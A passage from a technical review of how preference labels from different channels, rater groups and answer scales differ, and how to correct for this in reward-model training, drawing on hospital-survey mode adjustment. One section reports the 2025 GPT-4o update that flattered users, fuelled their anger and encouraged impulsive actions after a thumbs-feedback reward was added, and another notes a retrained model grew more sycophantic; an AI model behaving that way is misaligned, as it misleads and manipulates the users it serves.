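| "Don't know" option | Raters use it to avoid thinking, or to report honest doubt | Under 3% chose it in one experiment, and the other labels did not shift |
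| Suggested label on screen | Raters accept wrong suggestions | Several studies found this; explanations untested |
| Hard words in the instructions | Raters misunderstand the task | No labelling research known to them |

Eckman and colleagues interpret the experiment on tweets as showing that separate screens give better labels. The evidence that layout changes the labels is stronger than the evidence that separate screens improve them. More marks are not necessarily more accurate, and the model trained on one-screen labels was less accurate on offensive language but about average on hate speech. Kern and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, conclude that no layout was clearly best.

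The best-supported order effect is a slow decline in how likely people are to mark a tweet as hateful or offensive as they work through the task. Beck found this in the second study of his thesis, though the effect was small. The two layouts in which people went through all their tweets twice fit this pattern. People marked 59% of tweets as offensive when that question came in the first pass and 54.4% when it came in the second. For hateful, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%.

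The decline could have several causes. Tired raters may not bother to mark anything, people may get used to abuse, or one vile tweet may make the next look mild. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but say they did not test for it, and Eckman and colleagues note that the design of Beck's study could not separate the explanations. The cause matters to a developer because shorter sessions would help with fatigue but not with contrast between one item and the next.

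An item can affect the label given to the next one. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for correlations between consecutive labels in three crowdsourced datasets. People were more likely to repeat the label they had just given in some cases and less likely in others, and a poor item could raise or lower the next item's rating. Shuffling the items does not remove this noise and cannot make two channels alike. A paid rater who scores fifty answers in a row is exposed to sequence effects that hardly affect a voice user who gives one verdict a day.

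Survey respondents also learn which answers create more work, and some start to say "no" when "yes" leads to more questions. Beck found a similar effect in labelling, where people were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if flagging the error meant typing in the right value. Nobody seems to have tested for this effect in preference labels, but many collection screens could encourage it. If choosing a winner opens a box asking for reasons and declaring a tie does not, raters who are short of time have a motive to declare ties.

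There is some evidence that clearer instructions raise agreement on preference labels. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that judge answers about images, used expert raters paid $250 an hour. It reports that the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75 after the instructions told raters to look for omissions as well as errors, and to concentrate on major ones. The instructions may have raised agreement by narrowing what "better" meant, which is useful for a test of correctness. But labels collected before and after such a change may measure slightly different things.

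### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

A voice assistant is likely to ask which of two answers was better, while an older text dataset may hold a score for each answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, checked whether the two methods pick the same winners. People rated answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7, and people also compared the answers in pairs. For 500 pairs, the researchers turned the ratings into a winner or a tie and set them beside the direct comparisons:

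| Result for a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe roughly 60% of the labels as inconsistent, mostly because of ties. Ratings produced ties on 41% of pairs, partly because people gave many answers the top score of 7, which left no higher score for the better of two good answers. Direct comparisons produced ties on 31%. Opposite winners are rarer but more damaging, and they make up about a third of the pairs on which both methods produced a winner.

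The scale does not explain all of this disagreement, because people also disagree when they use the same one. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table's ratings against its rankings by the same rule gives 63.1%, while unrelated answers with the same number of ties would score about 56%. Changing the scale therefore altered the labels about as much as changing the person did. The comparison is rough because it is unclear how many people's answers went into each label in the table.

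Raters are not very consistent even when they use the same screen twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers side by side, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when the first verdict was "much better" and 59% when it was "slightly better". The samples are small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same". Still, developers should not expect two channels to agree more often than one person agrees with themselves. The result also suggests that reducing every mark to a winner and a loser discards information about which labels raters are likely to repeat.

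Ratings and rankings may also differ in how much noise they contain. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 art experts rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Rankings derived from each expert's comparisons agreed more closely across experts than rankings derived from each expert's ratings, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697, where 1 means identical rankings. The difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

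Each expert compared each painting about 24 times for each quality but rated it only once, so some advantage for comparisons is to be expected. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. Comparisons also avoid the problem that one expert may give a 4 where another would give a 3. But they don't show how good an expert thinks a painting is, since an expert who prefers one painting to another may think both are poor. Developers who need that information have a reason to keep ratings too, and some algorithms combine the two.

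It is unclear how far these results apply to text, because people can compare two paintings at a glance but have to read two long answers one after the other. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a channel that collects ratings is as noisy as one that collects comparisons.

### Crowdworkers, experts and ordinary users

Text labels often come from paid crowdworkers or specialists, and voice labels from whoever owns the device. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares crowdworkers with specialists using MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers.

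The two experts on an item disagreed with each other half the time, so a group "majority" often depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Jha avoids this by looking only at the 2,885 pairs where both members of each group agreed. On these pairs, experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In a second dataset, where a benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited judged the same items, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

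Jha treats 9.2% as a lower limit, since pairs on which people agree are easier. But two groups of the same kind would also disagree sometimes. Suppose experts and crowdworkers did not differ, and each person had a 20% chance of picking the less popular answer. Ignoring ties, two people who agree would both have picked the less popular answer about 6% of the time, and two such pairs of people would choose opposite answers in about 11% of cases. The 9.2% could therefore arise without any difference between the groups. To show a difference, Jha would also need to measure this rate between two groups of crowdworkers.

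Other results in the preprint suggest that the groups do differ somewhat. Using crowdworkers' labels instead of experts' changed the win rates of the dataset's six chatbots by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. By a rough calculation, random errors over some 3,500 comparisons per chatbot would usually cause smaller changes. The ranking stayed the same, but Jha shows that this was partly luck. Redrawing the items at random changed the order of at least one pair of chatbots 28% of the time, and the estimated chance rises to 86% with ten chatbots spread over the same range.

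Three AI judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha suggests that crowdworkers' labels may have shaped these models during training, but has no record of the training data to test this. The judges' verdicts also changed with details that should not matter. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of items, and one judge gave the same verdict on only 47% of items when the output format changed. A developer who pools labels from an AI judge and from people is therefore using at least one source that depends heavily on the setup.

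Crowdworkers may be noisier on demanding tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers applied the coding rules of published social science papers to texts. They agreed with the human coders less than those coders agreed with each other, and less than language models did. Trained coders have a clear advantage at applying written rules, so this result is weak evidence about preference tasks, such as choosing which of two jokes one likes better. On Coyne's account of raters' roles, a crowdworker's view of a joke may be better evidence of what a community thinks than a trained coder's view.

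Neither of Jha's datasets includes ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, the group that matters most for a voice assistant. Many other datasets can't be used to compare rater groups either. In PRISM, a single participant rates each conversation, and HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, contains combined scores with no record of who gave them. A developer who wants to compare groups later has to store each person's label separately from the start.

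### When a difference in labels reaches the model

A reward model can only learn differences that it can predict from the text, so the same share of reversed labels can have different effects. Suppose a new group of raters reverses 9.2% of another group's choices. If the reversals are random, they shrink the inferred gaps between responses, as inattentive raters do, but don't change the ranking. If the reversals all concern medical questions, because one group values caution there and the other values directness, a model trained on the new group's labels will learn the opposite preference for those questions, and a model trained on an even mixture will learn no preference.

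Among the rater groups that Beck's review covers, some differences in labels carried over into the trained models and some did not. Al Kuwatly and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Models trained on labels from native English speakers were more sensitive to attacks than models trained on labels from non-native speakers. Models also differed by the raters' age, but not significantly by their gender. Binns and colleagues (2017) found small differences between men's and women's labels for toxic comments, and the models trained on those labels behaved almost identically. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues (2022) had liberals and conservatives label political arguments, and the difference between the groups carried over into the models.

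Reward models can learn one rater's preferences quite precisely. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each person or AI model that rates research ideas. When tested on ratings from one AI rater, Haiku, the reward model trained on Haiku's ratings did 9 percentage points better than the one trained on ratings from another, Terra (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 12.5). Kern and colleagues found no such advantage when reward models were trained and tested on labels from the same screen layout. A likely reason is that an AI rater has steady preferences about content, which show in the text, whereas a layout mostly makes people a little quicker or slower to mark anything.

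The effect of the answer scale is less clear. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced both sets of labels because the human set was too small, so the experiment does not show how reward models trained on human ratings and comparisons would differ. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model.

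| How people judged the picks | Gain over Alpaca-7B's ordinary answers, model trained on ratings | Gain, model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favours the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback. Only the first row of the table gives much support for this, because the 0.7-point difference in the other row is well within chance for 553 instructions. Still, the apparent benefit of training on comparisons, nearly 6 points, disappeared when people judged by ratings. A developer who tests a pooled reward model on labels from only one channel could be misled in the same way.

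These experiments are too few and too different to show how often differences in labels lead to differences in the trained models. Most trained classifiers or used AI raters. For reward models trained on human preference labels, the clearest case is still the split between helpfulness and harmlessness labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied, but there the instructions openly conflicted. To test the effect of milder differences, such as a new screen or a different pool of workers, a developer would have to train one model on labels from each setup and check whether the two pick different winners more often than two models trained on labels from separate groups of raters who used the same setup.

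## Systems in use that combine answers from several channels

Some organisations already merge answers from several channels and act on the result. The best-documented example is a US survey of hospital patients, whose organisers have run randomised experiments on its channels since 2006. The survey doesn't collect preference labels, but its organisers face much the same problem as a developer combining typed and spoken labels.

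### Hospital scores from mail, telephone and web

The Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS) is a survey of recently discharged hospital patients. It covers topics such as how well the nurses communicated and how quiet the building was. Many questions offer the options "never", "sometimes", "usually" and "always", and a hospital's main score on each topic is the percentage of patients who choose the most favourable option. Hospitals decide how to reach their patients, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, publishes all the scores together.

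Patients answer more favourably by telephone than by mail, partly because people tend to pick the last option they hear, which is usually the most positive one. Without a correction, a hospital could raise its score just by switching from mail to telephone.

CMS works out the correction by assigning patients to modes at random within each hospital. Elliott points out in *The Rationale for Case-Mix and Mode Adjustments to AHRQ's CAHPS Surveys* that better-resourced hospitals might be more likely to telephone, so comparing hospitals that already use different modes could confuse the effect of the mode with the quality of care. The 2021 experiment covered 46 hospitals and more than 36,000 patients, according to CMS's *Updates to HCAHPS Survey Mode Adjustments, Effective January 2023* (2023).

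For each topic, CMS fits a regression that predicts a patient's answer from the survey mode, the patient's characteristics and the hospital. Each hospital has its own term in the regression, so the mode effect is estimated by comparing patients of the same hospital. If patients surveyed by telephone choose the top option 5 points more often than similar patients surveyed by mail, CMS subtracts 5 points from telephone scores. A published score is the raw score plus a correction for patient mix and a correction for mode.

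The patient-mix correction removes differences that have nothing to do with care. For example, patients who planned their stay in advance rate nurses' communication 5.4 points higher than similar patients who did not. Elliott imagines two hospitals that both score 64% after every other correction. At one, 49% of patients planned their stay, and at the other, 9% did. The national figure is 29%. The correction lowers the first hospital's score to 64 − 5.4 × (0.49 − 0.29), or about 63%, and raises the second's to about 65%.

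The mode correction is a fixed number for each topic. The table for 2023 and 2024 in CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Mode Adjustments of Top Box and Bottom Box Percentages* (2022) lists a 5.1-point deduction on nurse communication for hospitals that survey patients only by telephone. If such a hospital's share of top ratings is 80% after the patient-mix correction, CMS publishes 74.9%. For a hospital with the same share that surveys only by mail, the reference mode, CMS would publish 80%.

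Since January 2025, hospitals have also been able to start with a web survey, and CMS has used a new table. Under that table, the telephone-only hospital would lose 5.4 points and score 74.6%.

| Correction to the share of top ratings, in points | Until end of 2022 | 2023–2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse communication, telephone only | −4.2 | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Doctor communication, telephone only | −2.8 | −2.3 | −2.5 |
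| Communication about medicines, telephone only | −1.7 | −6.3 | −6.1 |
| Quietness, telephone only | −8.6 | −6.6 | −7.1 |
| Cleanliness, telephone only | −2.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Nurse communication, mail and telephone | −3.6 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Staff responsiveness, mail and telephone | −3.4 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

The first column comes from a 2016 experiment and the last two from the 2021 experiment. The correction for communication about medicines more than tripled between the two experiments, and the correction for staff responsiveness changed sign. Some of this change may be due to chance. CMS also suggests that when a hospital combines mail with telephone, different patients may now take part, or patients may now choose a different way to reply.

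A developer should therefore expect a correction for preference labels to go out of date. The users and outputs of a voice assistant probably change faster than hospital patients do. Keeping the corrections current is expensive, since the experiments of 2006 and 2016 each drew on more than 25,000 hospital stays, according to CMS's *Mode & Patient-Mix Adj*.

### Correcting for the channel that people were offered

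When a hospital uses several modes, the correction depends on the protocol, not on how each patient replied. Suppose a hospital emails a link to a web survey and telephones those who don't respond. Patients who ignore the email and answer the call may, for example, be busier or in worse health than those who click the link. A correction based on the mode they used would partly remove such differences, and random assignment to protocols could no longer guarantee a fair comparison. This would be the bias that Tomova and colleagues warn about when researchers condition on a mode that people chose.

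CMS separates patients by whether the hospital has a valid email address for them, because those without one never receive the web survey. Under a protocol of web followed by telephone, the correction for nurse communication is −2.2 points for patients with an email address and −5.4, the telephone-only correction, for those without. Elliott, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Updated Adjustment of the HCAHPS Survey for New Modes of Survey Administration*, found that telephone-only answers were more positive than mail answers, while most other differences between protocols were small and went in both directions.

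The same reasoning applies to an assistant that lets users either tap or speak a verdict. The developer should record which options each user had as well as the one they used. If an experiment offers speech to a random half of users, the developer needs this record to compare users who were offered speech with those who weren't, which is the only randomised comparison.

### An objection from a large hospital system

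Elliott expects a hospital's corrected score to stay the same when the hospital changes survey mode, even though its raw score moves. In *Survey Mode Matters!*, Rajotte and Cordola (2024) examined a system of more than 140 hospitals that had switched from telephone to mail surveys. Ratings fell significantly, and they concluded that the CMS corrections were too small to account for the difference.

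This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The quality of care may have changed over the same period, and the people who answered by mail differed from those who answered by telephone on every demographic characteristic the survey records. The patient-mix correction adjusts only for differences that those characteristics capture.

Rajotte and Cordola also found that the effect of the mode sometimes depended on patient characteristics, which is a good reason to doubt a single national correction. Suppose telephoning raises scores by 8 points among older patients and 2 points among younger ones. If the experiment has equal numbers of each, CMS will estimate a correction of 5 points. A hospital where 90% of patients are older needs a correction of 7.4 points, so its published telephone score will be 2.4 points too high. The complaint from one hospital system could therefore be correct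 even if the national experiment's estimate is accurate.

### Why correcting an average does not repair a label

If 80 out of 100 patients surveyed by telephone give the top rating, the correction implies that about 75 of the 100 would have given it by mail. It doesn't show which patients would have answered differently, or how many. For example, fifteen might have switched from the top rating to a lower one and ten from a lower rating to the top, for a net change of five. CMS doesn't need these details because it publishes only the percentage.

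A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it matters which ones the developer changes. Suppose an experiment shows that listeners choose the shorter of two answers 60% of the time and readers 50%. The developer could make the averages equal by reversing a random sixth of the listeners' votes for short answers. But the whole difference might come from requests for recipes:

| Share choosing the shorter answer | Readers | Listeners | Listeners after the correction |
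|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Opening hours | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The corrected average matches the readers' average, but the recipe labels still favour short answers. The labels about opening hours, which needed no correction, now favour long ones. A reward model trained on them would learn a preference that neither group had.

CMS limits this problem by estimating a separate correction for each topic. A developer could do the same for each kind of prompt, but this would help only if the kind of prompt predicts the channel difference. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, it did not significantly predict the difference. The shifts on individual prompts nearly cancelled out, so correcting the average would have left almost all of the difference.

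The hospital correction also has a narrower purpose. CMS uses one number to remove both selection and measurement effects, because neither reflects the quality of care. A developer, however, may want to keep a selection effect, such as voice users' real preference for short answers.

CMS also doesn't have to decide whether mail or telephone answers are more truthful. If it used telephone as the reference instead of mail, all hospitals' scores on a topic would rise by the same amount, without changing their ranking. The choice of reference channel matters more for a reward model, because the channels can disagree about which chatbot response is better, and the developer will train a chatbot to produce the preferred responses.

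### ChatGPT's thumbs and the GPT-4o update

A developer can turn each feedback source into its own reward signal and add the signals together, instead of correcting labels from different channels and merging them. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

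OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

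The weight given to each signal can determine whether training discourages or encourages flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the flattering answer's total is 0.7 points lower (−0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7), so training discourages flattery. If the weights are 60% and 40%, its total is 0.2 points higher (−0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2), so training encourages it.

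Now suppose the thumbs signal scores flattering and non-flattering answers equally. With 60% of the weight on the primary signal, the flattering answer is 0.6 points behind, compared with 0.9 points when the weight was 90%. Training would still discourage flattery, but less strongly, so some other change in the update could then make it favor flattery. Telling these cases apart would require the weights and scores, which OpenAI's account does not include.

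There are other reasons we can't isolate the effect of the feedback channel in this episode. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It calls its explanation an early assessment. Even if the thumbs signal was the main cause, it could differ from OpenAI's other signals in who gave the feedback, what they had asked, whether they saw one answer or two, and why they chose to give it. We also can't tell from this episode whether the same users would have given different verdicts by voice.

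OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* goes further and says that OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction and less to whether an answer was really helpful. That is plausible, but the brief presents one of several suspected causes as the explanation.

The episode is better evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The results were good, and OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. It later called this the wrong decision. A test that relies partly on thumbs ratings is poorly suited to finding faults in a model trained to get good ones. The developer needs at least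 one test that does not depend on the new channel.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a similar signal with more safeguards. Its reward model predicts how likely users are to give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predicted rate correlated at 0.95 with the real rate. The model therefore predicts the reaction well, but this result doesn't show whether the reaction identifies useful answers. The paper warns that the signal mainly captures positive tone, and recommends using it only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

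Training on paid raters' preferences can also make a model more sycophantic, even without a thumbs signal. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the people who had supplied PRISM's ratings to return two years later. They talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's general-purpose model, and another was a version further trained on all the PRISM raters' preferences. The raters preferred the retrained model, but it was also more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. PRISM's labels had all come from one kind of screen, so a developer who removes a thumbs signal can't assume that the remaining labels won't encourage sycophancy.

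### Answers that may not be preferences

Whether the labels in a pool reflect preferences at all is a separate question, which Ghafouri and colleagues examine in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. They distinguish four kinds of answer. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They then sorted these cases by kind:

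| Kind of answer | What it reflects | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
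| Genuine preference | A real view, here one that is still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

They recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences with caution, fix the task that produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

These distinctions help in understanding differences between channels. A listener may prefer a warmer answer because warmth is easier to notice in speech, which would make the label a constructed preference. Another listener may choose at random after missing half of the second answer, which would make the label an artifact. Better sound would reduce random choices of this kind but might not affect the preference for warmth.

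However, the counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. Nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case partly by whether they could imagine a stable preference about that kind of content. They could imagine none about a greeting, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes.

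Consistent labels also don't prove that people using different channels are judging the same thing. If readers always took "helpful" to mean one thing and listeners another, the labels from each channel would pass a repeat test, but pooling them would mix answers to two different questions.

### How far similar prompts justify the conclusion

To estimate how often people score inconsistently, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of highly similar items scored by the same person, and 136 of these pairs (19.91%) had scores at least 15 points apart.

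Almost all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater scored two texts that differed at least slightly and may have had a reason to prefer one. The 44 strictest cases are better evidence, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many equally strict pairs received similar scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. This and the overall figure of 19.91% can both be correct only if the more consistent raters supplied most of the pairs, or if the median leaves out raters with no inconsistent pairs.

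Identical answers can appear in different circumstances. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), raters scored answers from up to four models together at the start of a conversation, so a greeting might get 50 because the one beside it was friendlier. At later turns, raters scored two answers from the same model, which could easily be identical if they were short. In one of the 44 cases, a rater gave 100 and 50 to the same reply about investing, after the same message of thanks. Both copies probably came from a single turn of one conversation, and the rater may have felt obliged to score them differently rather than changed their mind over time.

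PluriHarms is further from preference labels because its raters score how harmful a prompt is rather than judge an AI's answer. It contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a looser standard of similarity and found seven pairs of similar prompts. In 240 of the 673 cases (35.66%) where one person scored both prompts in a pair, the scores were at least 15 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the seven pairs equivalent and expected people to score the other four differently. In one of those four, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about pupils, which they judged more invasive. In 106 cases, the prompt they classified as more harmful scored more than 15 points higher. These cases make up 44% of the 240 apparent inconsistencies, but the researchers themselves thought those judgements correct.

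Their stricter count is more informative. It includes 47 cases where scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, and 31 where a rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. Together these make up 11.6% of the cases. It is also debatable whether some of the pairs are equivalent. In one pair, both prompts ask for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. Raters gave an average of 79.6 to the request to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and 64.7 to the request to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first may sound more like sabotage. The average scores for the other two equivalent pairs differed by about 1 point or less.

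The link between inconsistency and leniency has a similar weakness. Ghafouri and colleagues call raters inconsistent if their scores vary a lot within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of their own scores. The less consistent half of raters gave lower harm scores, which produced the 13.2-point difference mentioned earlier. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. A rater who scores mild cases of animal cruelty lower than severe ones will look less consistent and more lenient than a rater who gives every case a 95. Excluding the rater who makes that distinction could make the labels worse.

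*PRISM-X* also provides results that suggest the labels contain some useful information. Two years after the original PRISM study, the same people preferred a model trained on PRISM ratings, which would be unlikely if most of those ratings were meaningless. The ratings can be useful on average even if people would change many of them when asked again.

### What public datasets record about channel and rater

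To look for channel differences in existing labels, a developer needs a record of the channel, device and rater for each label. PRISM has unusually detailed records of its raters. Each rating has a pseudonymous rater ID, linked to a profile of the person's background, experience with language models and stated preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues note that other datasets often lack rater IDs. HelpSteer2, which has combined scores, is an example.

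PRISM doesn't need to record the channel separately, because everyone read the answers on the same web interface and moved a slider. If a developer merges PRISM with a set of voice labels, the dataset name will identify the channel, but also the raters, prompts, models and year of collection. No statistical model can separate these from the channel unless some people or items appear in both datasets. Scale AI's voice comparisons and Broukhim and colleagues' experiment can't provide this overlap for spoken verdicts, because people in both vote on a screen.

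Other parts of the rater setup can vary within a single dataset. In PRISM, scores were closer together at later turns than at the start of a conversation, because the later answers came from one model and resembled each other. A developer who treats the size of a gap as the strength of a preference should keep these turns separate. The PRISM rater profile doesn't include the rater's device, which makes it harder to recover. The device could matter because four answers that fit side by side on a laptop may appear one after another on a phone.

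*PRISM-X* used rater IDs to invite people back, and its new data are linked to their earlier profiles. An account ID for a voice assistant would identify a rater less reliably, because a household may share one smart speaker.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that most widely used preference datasets also lack the repeated items or timing records needed for consistency checks. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge one rater's consistency. Getting 15 repeats at an 8% rate takes about 190 labels from the same person. A paid rater can supply these in a few sessions, but someone who gives a voice assistant one verdict a week would need more than three and a half years.

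## Methods for correcting channel differences in reward-model training

A developer who finds that voice and text labels differ can try to correct for the difference instead of pooling the labels unchanged or discarding one set. Each of the several existing corrections relies on a different assumption about how the channels differ. No published study seems to have applied any of them to preference labels from two channels and then checked the resulting reward model. Tests so far have used simulated feedback, survey answers, or real raters who all worked on the same kind of screen.

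| Method | What it assumes about the channels | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised collection | Very little | Survey experiments |
| Separate rating thresholds | Same ranking of answers, different use of the scale | Simulated ratings |
| Slope and bias per channel | Gaps differ by a constant factor, plus a few known biases | Simulated feedback |
| Partial pooling | Raters or prompts vary around a common average | Real ratings from one interface |
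| One reward, one likelihood per feedback type | Same underlying reward | Simulated feedback |
| Separate reward models | Same features matter, with different weights | Small test on real raters in one channel |
| Filtering raters | Inconsistency is error | Real ratings from one interface |
| Imputation | A known link between answers in the two modes | Surveys |

### Collecting labels that allow a correction

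Most of these methods need a bridging sample, because the channel's effect can't be isolated when different people label different pairs in each channel. The randomised part can be small. *DIY MI* (Kolenikov, 2014) describes a 2012 US survey that used the web for most people and telephoned those who had not responded, for example because they had no internet access. The organisers also assigned 13% of cases at random to the telephone, without offering them the web. Comparing this random 13% with the rest avoids the selection effects that come with follow-up calls. A voice assistant could copy this design by sending a random share of its requests for a verdict to the user's phone screen.

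Without random assignment, the developer has to adjust for everything that influences both the choice of channel and the preference. *Evaluating mode effects in mixed-mode survey data using covariate adjustment models* (2014) warns that this adjustment rests on strong assumptions, which most studies ignore. The developer can easily record age and education, but not whether a voice user was in a hurry. The article proposes using variables that explain the measurement effect instead. For voice labels, one candidate is whether the user replayed an answer, but the method would work only if such variables captured every way in which listening changes the user's judgment.

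The developer should randomize the order of the two answers and store that order with the label. In the earlier example of listeners who favour the answer they heard last, the better answer won 88% of the time when heard second and 50% when heard first, or 2 and 0 in log-odds. Half the sum of these is 1, the true gap between the answers, and half the difference is also 1, the bonus for coming second. A model with a term for position can therefore recover the true gap, which shuffling alone can't do.

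If the same raters judge some pairs by reading and others by listening, their personal leniency affects both channels equally and cancels out of the comparison. Half the raters should start with reading and half with listening, so that the effects of tiredness and practice are not mistaken for channel effects.

The developer also has to keep part of the bridging sample out of training. One useful test gives the reward model only the voice labels for some of the shared pairs and measures how well it predicts what readers chose. The corrected model should outperform both a model trained on uncorrected labels and one trained without any voice labels. If it outperforms only the first, the correction has made the voice labels less harmful but not useful.

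Good design cannot fix labels that a developer has already collected without recording the channel, the order or the rater. A bridging sample also measures the channel difference only for the kinds of prompts it includes.

### Separate thresholds for ratings

If two groups agree on which answers are better but use the rating scale differently, the developer can correct how the ratings translate into rewards. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method for learning from several kinds of feedback, use a standard model for this. It places cut-offs along the reward scale, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings, and learns their positions from the data:

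P(rating = k) = F(ψ_k − r) − F(ψ_{k−1} − r)

Here r is the answer's reward, ψ_k is the cut-off between ratings k and k + 1, and F(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The cut-offs need not be evenly spaced, so moving from 4 to 5 can require a larger increase in reward than moving from 3 to 4.

Baur and colleagues fitted the model to ratings that a program had generated. A developer could extend it by giving each channel its own cut-offs between ratings. If an answer has a reward of 1, and the cut-off between 3 and 4 is 1 for readers and 0.5 for listeners, then 50% of readers and 62% of listeners will give the answer at least a 4. A model that includes both cut-offs will treat a listener's 4 as weaker praise than a reader's 4. This removes the error in the earlier example, where a generous listener rated one answer higher than a strict reader rated a better one.

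To learn both sets of cut-offs, the developer needs ratings of the same answers in both channels, or answers assigned to the channels at random. Otherwise, the developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether a channel with many high ratings has generous raters or good answers.

A developer who wants to turn slider scores into winners can use a cruder version, with a separate cut-off for each channel. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, the median gap between two scores when raters declared a winner was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners, so cut-offs of 34 and 20 would keep half of the decided pairs in each channel. However, keeping the same share from each channel assumes that the groups differ only in how they use the slider. If listeners find the answers more alike, the method will treat their weak preferences as strong ones.

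Moving a threshold can change a label between a tie and a preference. Because it can't reverse a preference, it doesn't help with prompts where readers and listeners disagree about which answer is better.

### A slope and bias for each channel

Comparisons need a different correction, because raters in one channel may choose the better answer less reliably than raters in the other. The developer can use the earlier formula, which has a slope and bias for each channel, after setting the text slope to 1 and the text bias to 0. One channel has to be the reference because doubling every reward and halving every slope would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Training then fits the rewards, the voice slope and the voice biases to maximize the joint probability of all the labels.

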